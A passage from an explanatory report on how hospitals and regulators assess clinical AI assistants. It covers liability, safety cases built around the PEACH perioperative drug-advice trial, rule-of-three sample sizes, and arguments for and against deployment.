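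A hospital or its staff may also use an assistant for something other than its intended purpose. Under the MHRA's approach, the letter-drafting version does not gain a medical purpose just because an anaesthetist asks it for a dose, but the supplier should have designed against foreseeable misuse. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital takes on the supplier's duties if it deliberately repurposes an assistant so that it becomes high-risk. Setting up a general-purpose chatbot to advise on treatment could count.

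Both uses have the same severity rating in the sample hazard log, so device status is a poor guide to how much testing a hospital should do. The letter-drafting version may reach the hospital without an outside safety review, so the hospital has reason to test it more thoroughly.

### Who answers for a missed error

Regulators decide whether a supplier may sell a product. If a patient is injured, a court decides who must pay compensation, and more than one party can be liable. A doctor who signs a discharge letter without reading it may be negligent. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and for its own mistakes, such as buying an untested assistant or ignoring a known fault. The supplier may be liable if the product was defective or the advertising was misleading.

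Suppose a patient has a stroke because the assistant left the apixaban out of her letter. The doctor approved the letter in 20 seconds, the hospital had switched off the required restart field, and the supplier had changed the model without telling anyone. The doctor, hospital and supplier may all share the blame. It is still uncertain how courts will divide it, especially in the United States, where the supplier may argue that a trained professional approved the letter before it was sent.

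Patients in the EU should soon find it easier to sue a supplier. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and the technology is so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove one.

American provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). By contrast, NHS England says users remain responsible for checking an AI scribe's output before they rely on it.

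The providers have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is a good one when applied to the model itself. Only the supplier can see how the product fails across all its customers, and it is unfair to blame a doctor for missing an error that most doctors would miss. But the supplier can't control whether a hospital trains its staff or gives them time to read. A sensible contract would make the supplier pay for product defects and unannounced changes, and make the hospital pay for how it uses the assistant, though it usually can't stop the patient from suing either one.

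### Are the rules too lax or too slow?

Many doctors think regulators are too permissive. The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that AI scribes do more than record, because they select what is important enough to include. It objects that similar products can face different rules because of how their makers market them, and warns that clinicians and hospitals will bear more responsibility for errors. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also object that the MHRA's decision relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess.

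The college is right about summaries. An anaesthetist who reads that a patient takes no blood thinners will act on it, whether or not the supplier calls the summary "administrative". The problem is greater with general-purpose chatbots, because doctors use them for medical questions even though their makers can avoid making any medical claims.

But the protection that British scribes lost in July was limited. Suppliers on the NHS's approved list previously had to register their products as class I devices, the lowest class. The MHRA requires outside certification only from class IIa upwards, so class I suppliers largely vouched for their own products. The more important loss is their legal duty to monitor their products and report serious incidents. 8fold Governance's *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* advises NHS buyers to check for themselves whether a product's functions make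 it a device.

A hospital that wants more assurance can choose a certified scribe. In TORTUS's *How to buy AVT* (2026), the company's chief executive says its product became the first scribe to gain British class IIa certification, in June 2026. He recommends that hospitals buy only class IIa scribes, and declares his conflict of interest. Certification means an outside body has examined the supplier's evidence, but it doesn't replace a local test.

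Suppliers and business groups worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, which represents technology companies, welcomes the clarity of the British decision. These groups stand to gain from lighter rules, but delay can also harm patients.

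Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, has proposed a compromise in his draft PATIENT AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), the bill would focus scrutiny on higher-risk tools and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Faster reviews could also make patients safer by getting corrected versions to hospitals sooner.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). This is reasonable for drafted letters if reviewers regularly check a sample against the chart and staff have time to correct mistakes. It would be unreasonable for doses during an operation, because the first sign of a fault could be a cardiac arrest.

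## Writing the safety case and deciding how much evidence is enough

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice of writing them began in the nuclear industry and spread to petrochemicals, the military and the railways, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. English hospitals must write a safety case, and NHS guidance also entitles them to ask for the supplier's. Hospitals elsewhere can write one voluntarily.

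The *claim* states what is safe, for whom and under what conditions. The *evidence* consists of test results, design documents and monitoring data. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without the argument, a reader can't tell why 300 error-free discharge letters should make anyone confident about a drug dose. *Artificial intelligence in health care* cites the Health Foundation's view that writing a safety case exposes unstated assumptions and makes them easier to challenge.

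A safety case can also be an empty exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Hospital staff who already like an assistant could easily make the same mistake, so they should write down the strongest objection to each claim and answer it.

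### A safety case for advice on drugs before an operation

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant for its preoperative clinic. A nurse or junior doctor enters the patient's history, and the assistant advises which regular drugs the patient should stop and how many days before the operation. The top claim might be:

**For adults having planned surgery at this hospital, advice from version 1 of the assistant on stopping regular drugs, used with the clinic's checks, leads to no more serious harm than the clinic's present practice.**

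The wording excludes emergencies, later versions and other hospitals. The claim is about the whole clinic, not just the model, in line with the whole-system approach of *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The claim depends on five narrower ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The advice matches the hospital's approved protocol | Silent trial on consecutive patients, plus cases from the hazard log | The protocol may be incomplete or wrong |
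| The assistant refers questions that the protocol doesn't settle | Cases that experts marked as unclear beforehand | It may have to refer so many questions that it is of little use |
| The clinic's checks stop serious errors before the patient gets the advice | Planted-error test, including any automatic check | Staff ask because they don't know the answer |
| Patients suffer no more serious harm than before | Comparison of bleeding, clots and other complications | Serious harm is too rare for one hospital to measure |
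| The hospital will notice if the assistant becomes less safe | Fixed model version, sampled checks and a rehearsed shutdown | Staff may never connect a complication with the advice |

Singapore General Hospital has tested an assistant of this kind. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 35 of the hospital's protocols included in its instructions. In a silent trial, nurses and junior doctors made their own decisions and then asked PEACH the same questions. The researchers ran each of the 80 questions three times, and PEACH answered correctly 232 times out of 240.

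PEACH made one error in all three runs. It advised stopping empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of the three days the hospital required. Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of diabetes drug that can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood around the time of an operation. The protocol gave a three-day rule for SGLT2 inhibitors but listed only dapagliflozin as an example. When the researchers added empagliflozin and the other drugs in that class, PEACH gave the right answer all three times.

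Other models may have similar gaps. In *Integrating large language models into clinical pharmacy education*, models answered 24 questions about drugs used around the time of stomach-cancer surgery, and three times they left newly marketed drugs out of their examples of a drug class.

PEACH's wrong answer would have been correct in Britain, where the consensus statement *Elective peri‐operative management of adults taking glucagon‐like peptide‐1 receptor agonists* recommends stopping SGLT2 inhibitors one day before surgery. The statement describes the evidence for this as limited. *Preoperative management of diabetes mellitus* lists two days in Australian and New Zealand guidelines and three to four in American ones. A safety case should therefore name the protocol used to judge answers and include evidence that a pharmacist has checked that protocol for gaps.

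The assistant also has to find the right part of the protocol. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports high-risk errors in 12.0% of answers when models had no supporting documents, 9.6% with ordinary document search, and 2.6% when they were given clean evidence. If a supplier tested its product by giving it the correct page, the hospital needs to repeat the test with the search switched on.

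Referring unclear questions to anaesthetists is difficult because the protocols leave many questions unanswered. Ke and colleagues recorded whether the protocols contained the answer to 54 PEACH questions, and found it for only 27. Referring the other 27 would create a lot of work for anaesthetists, but answering them would mean relying on the model's general knowledge and judgement.

The quality of a model's advice can vary between parts of the same recommendation. *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* (Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız, 2026) tested four models on 100 invented cases of patients taking drugs that prevent clots. Two anaesthetists rated the decision to stop or continue the drug as appropriate in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. They rated the timing as appropriate in 56% to 94.5%. They would have applied the full recommendation in only 22.5%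 of cases for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the four.

Many of GPT-5.4's worst-rated explanations contained the same general assurance that the patient's clotting tests were fine and a spinal injection was safe. A nurse would have little reason to doubt it. But the researchers asked each question only once and had no doctors answer the same cases, so we can't tell from the study whether the models did worse than the clinic's doctors would have.

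The ratings also group excessive caution with recklessness, but a safety case should count them separately. *Assessing Patient Understanding and Adherence to Preoperative Medication Advice* cites a bleeding rate of 10.8% in surgical patients on newer blood thinners such as apixaban, compared with 0.8% overall. It also cites a rise in clots from 1.3% to 15.2% when patients with an irregular heartbeat stopped blood thinners too early or unnecessarily. Patients on these drugs are often sicker, so bad timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference in bleeding, but errors in either direction can be serious.

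Earlier trials give little reason to rely on the clinic's nurses to notice a wrong interval. A better control is to compare each interval automatically with a table that pharmacists have approved. The assistant would still be useful for finding the relevant drugs in a long history, and the table would supply the number of days.

### How many clean cases are enough

If an assistant's true rate of severe failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

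**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. To show that severe failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases without one. If it finds one failure, it needs about 47,000 cases in total.

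The Singapore clinic sees around 120 patients a day, or about 30,000 in a year of 250 working days, so the hospital would need a year of perfect results. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every case, the checking would take 5,000 hours.

PEACH's trial was far too small for such a claim, and two of its 80 questions produced an answer that could have caused major harm. Ke and colleagues report that PEACH's accuracy after the correction was 97.9%, significantly above 95%, but they counted three answers to each question as independent. PEACH's first answers were right for 78 of the 80 questions, and an assistant with a true accuracy of 95% would do at least that well about 23% of the time.

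Suppose 300 test cases without a serious error show that at most 1% of the assistant's advice is seriously wrong, and an automatic check catches all of 300 planted errors, so it misses at most 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for seriously wrong advice that gets past the check, based on only 600 cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than intended. But if real errors are harder to catch than planted ones, the result is too optimistic, and no calculation can rule that out. The hospital therefore has to argue that the check would catch the assistant's real errors, for example because it uses the approved table and not another language model.

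Showing that patients do better takes a different calculation. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this formula for the number of patients in each group:

**patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

*P₁* and *P₂* are the shares of patients with a bad outcome in the two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The last bracket is needed when a trial randomises clinicians instead of patients. Each clinician treats *m* patients, and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are among one clinician's patients.

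Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients in each group if *ρ* is zero. If each clinician treats 100 patients and *ρ* is 0.01, the number almost doubles, to 21,500. For severe harm, detecting a fall from 2 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 patients in each group even without clustering, which is far too many for a single hospital.

### Why the sums can mislead

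The calculations assume that the test cases resemble the patients who will use the clinic. Of the 69 PEACH questions with a full patient history, 42 concerned patients with mild illness and 27 concerned patients with severe illness. None concerned the next grade up, illness that constantly threatens life. Even a large test can include few patients at high risk. If 1 in 200 patients takes a risky combination of drugs, 30,000 cases without a failure include only 150 of these patients, so the failure rate among them could still be 2%.

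The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they detect only 70% of severe failures, the hospital needs about 43,000 cases with no detected severe failure instead of 30,000. If they use the same faulty protocol as the assistant, they will miss the resulting errors however many cases they read. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a tool for deciding which surgical patients need extra medical care, tested on 6,193 cases. Physicians gave feedback on only 17% of them, so the reported accuracy may not apply to the rest.

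Any change to the model or its instructions weakens the earlier evidence, because even a change that sounds like an improvement can add errors. When Asgari and colleagues had a model extract the facts from a consultation before writing the note, the number of major hallucinations in 25 notes rose from 4 with an earlier method to 25. If a supplier updates its model every three months, the Singapore clinic would see about 7,500 patients between updates. Even with no failures among them, it could show only that the failure rate was below 1 in 2,500. A hospital may reasonably carry over some evidence after a small change, but it has to explain why the change couldn't affect the advice.

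Pooling results from many hospitals may not solve the shortage of cases, because hospitals that use the same model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose 30,000 pooled cases consist of 500 kinds of question, each asked 60 times. For an error that depends only on the kind of question, the pooled cases provide about as much evidence as 500 independent cases, so the upper limit on the error rate is 0.6% instead of 0.01%.

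A shared error also injures more people before anyone notices it. Suppose 200 hospitals each treat 30,000 surgical patients a year, and the assistant gives wrong advice about a drug that 1 in 1,000 of them takes. About 6,000 patients a year get the wrong advice, whereas a mistake in one hospital's own protocol would affect 30. If 1 in 100 is harmed, there are 60 injuries a year in total, but each hospital sees only about one every three years. Comparing hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, since all of them would have about the same rate.

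Sharing a model lets the supplier correct an error everywhere at once. For this to work, hospitals have to report suspected errors, with the model version, to a common database. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) cites guidance that counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events, so hospitals needn't wait for an injury before reporting. Suppliers should also release updates to a few hospitals first, which limits the damage from a faulty update and leaves the other hospitals for comparison.

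### How aviation and drug regulators handle rare failures

Under rule 25.1309 of the American and European standards for large airliners, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may cause it. Regulators' guidance sets the limit at about one such failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

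Aircraft makers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and the independence of their backups. They don't assign a failure rate to software. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, they trace the code back to written requirements and follow stricter development and testing procedures when a fault would be more dangerous.

Neither method transfers easily to a language model. Nobody can trace its billions of adjustable numbers to requirements, and a second model is a poor backup because it may make the same mistakes. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) adds that the same input can produce different outputs, which traditional safety methods were not designed for. But a hospital can adopt the rule against single faults, which here means that a wrong answer should not be able to kill a patient unless something other than the assistant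 also fails.

Drug regulators accept more uncertainty at launch. Under ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, about 1,500 people should have taken a new drug for long-term use in a condition that isn't life-threatening before it is approved. If none of them suffers a particular reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 500. Companies and regulators look for rarer reactions after the drug goes on sale, and can add warnings or withdraw it.

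This is a more realistic model for a hospital assistant, but launching with limited evidence is reasonable only if the hospital keeps the assistant's version fixed and logs both its advice and what staff did with it. Unlike a drug, whose ingredients stay the same and whose prescriptions show who took it, an assistant can change overnight, and the record may not show who followed its advice.

### Three standards for acceptable risk

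The standard in the worked example is *no worse than current care*. No trial can prove that two risks are exactly equal, so the hospital has to choose the largest increase in risk it would tolerate. Suppose 2% of patients have a bad outcome under both systems. Ruling out an increase of more than half a percentage point takes about 12,300 patients in each group, which is more than it takes to detect an improvement of the same size. In a clinic with 30,000 patients a year, that margin would still allow up to 150 extra bad outcomes annually. A hospital that wants a smaller margin needs a larger trial.

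The standard *better than current care* requires evidence of a benefit and a fair measure of current care. Requiring a benefit makes sense if the assistant costs money or erodes staff skills. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis and is not a language model. They defined four kinds of dangerous decision and looked for them in old intensive care records. After they retrained the system to avoid these decisions, it chose them 12% less often than clinicians had.

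Some of the clinicians' "dangerous" decisions may have been sensible. In one scenario, clinicians gave little or no treatment to patients with very low blood pressure 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Counting deliberate choices as errors makes the assistant look better than it is.

*As low as reasonably practicable* is a standard from British safety law that requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A hospital therefore can't defend a preventable error by pointing out that nurses make the same error more often. If a table of approved intervals would prevent the empagliflozin mistake at little cost, the hospital has to install it. However, "grossly disproportionate" leaves a lot to judgement,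 and a hospital could use up its budget on small risks from the assistant while ignoring larger ones elsewhere.

The sensible approach is to require that the assistant not increase total serious harm and that the hospital reduce each hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Both requirements are needed because a carelessly designed assistant could meet the first, and an assistant with every reasonably practicable safeguard could still be more dangerous than the nurses.

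### Can an average gain justify a new kind of harm?

Suppose the assistant reduces serious harm overall but causes some injuries that would not have happened without it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Cause of serious harm, per 30,000 patients | Clinic now | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff forget or misread the protocol | 12 | 4 |
| Assistant gives wrong advice that nobody catches | 0 | 5 |
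| All causes | 12 | 9 |

The argument for using the assistant is that three fewer patients would be injured. Doctors already accept such trade-offs when they give clot-dissolving drugs, which save many stroke patients from disability but cause fatal brain bleeding in a few. Injuries under the present system are more familiar, but the 12 patients who suffer them matter just as much as the 5 whom the assistant would injure.

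That argument is strongest if nobody can tell in advance who will be injured, because each patient then faces a lower risk with the assistant. It is much weaker if all five take newly approved drugs that the assistant handles badly. Patients on those drugs would face a higher risk so that others could benefit, and the clinic could avoid this by sending them to a pharmacist. A clinic patient also may not know that software helped write her instructions, whereas a stroke patient or her family can usually discuss the risk of the drug beforehand.

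An average gain can justify a new kind of harm, but only if the hospital has looked for groups whose risk goes up and excluded them where it can. The hospital also needs to be confident that the gain is real, because a fall from 12 injuries to 9 could easily be due to chance.

### The best case for deployment, and the best case against

Supporters of deployment can point out that care without AI also injures people. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) estimated that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million. For each of several major diseases, they multiplied the number of people with the disease by the estimated share misdiagnosed and the share seriously harmed, then extrapolated to other diseases.

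Such totals are disputed because small differences in assumptions become large when multiplied across a country. A 2022 report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that misdiagnosis in emergency departments leads to about 250,000 deaths a year. Emergency physicians objected that the figure relied on a Canadian study with one such death among about 500 patients. With a single death, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%.

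Doctors also disagree about which deaths better care would have prevented. In Hayward and Hofer (2001), doctors reviewed deaths at American veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but estimated that only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health with the best care.

Even the lower estimates indicate a serious problem, but none of these figures measures what a preoperative assistant would prevent. The hospital needs its own clinic's error rate from the silent trial to estimate that.

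The shortage of clinicians is a stronger argument for using assistants in some countries than in others. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries are among people who had already reached the health system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* argues that assistants could give isolated health workers the specialist advice they lack. In practice, these workers may have to choose between an imperfect assistant and no advice at all.

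Delay can also harm patients. If an assistant would prevent four serious injuries a year in one clinic, a year of extra testing leads to four avoidable injuries there, or 800 across 200 similar clinics. A hospital is likely to give these injuries too little weight because nobody will investigate whether the delay caused them.

One argument against rapid adoption is that these benefits are mostly hypothetical. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that PEACH did not significantly reduce the overall time doctors spent on documentation in a later randomised trial. The Kenyan trial did not establish a reduction in treatment failures either. If the assistant instead causes four extra injuries a year in each clinic, rapid adoption by 200 clinics would cause 800 extra injuries a year, and the statistics above suggest that the harm could take years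 to detect.

A clinic with no anaesthetist also lacks the specialist who could correct the assistant's mistakes, so an error rate that is tolerable in a well-staffed hospital could be dangerous there. There are usually alternatives to the assistant, too. For preoperative drugs, a hospital could buy a simple lookup tool or pay for more pharmacist hours, and either might prevent many of the same errors without introducing new ones.

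In the worked example, the case against is convincing if the assistant generates the stopping times and a busy nurse is the only check. It is much less convincing if the assistant only identifies the drugs, the approved table supplies the times, and an anaesthetist confirms every decision about blood thinners. The hospital could reasonably start a supervised pilot of this second version after a few hundred error-free test cases, because a severe error would have to get past a separate control. It should still test whether the assistant overlooks drugs in the history, since the table can't give a stopping time for apixaban if the assistant missed it.
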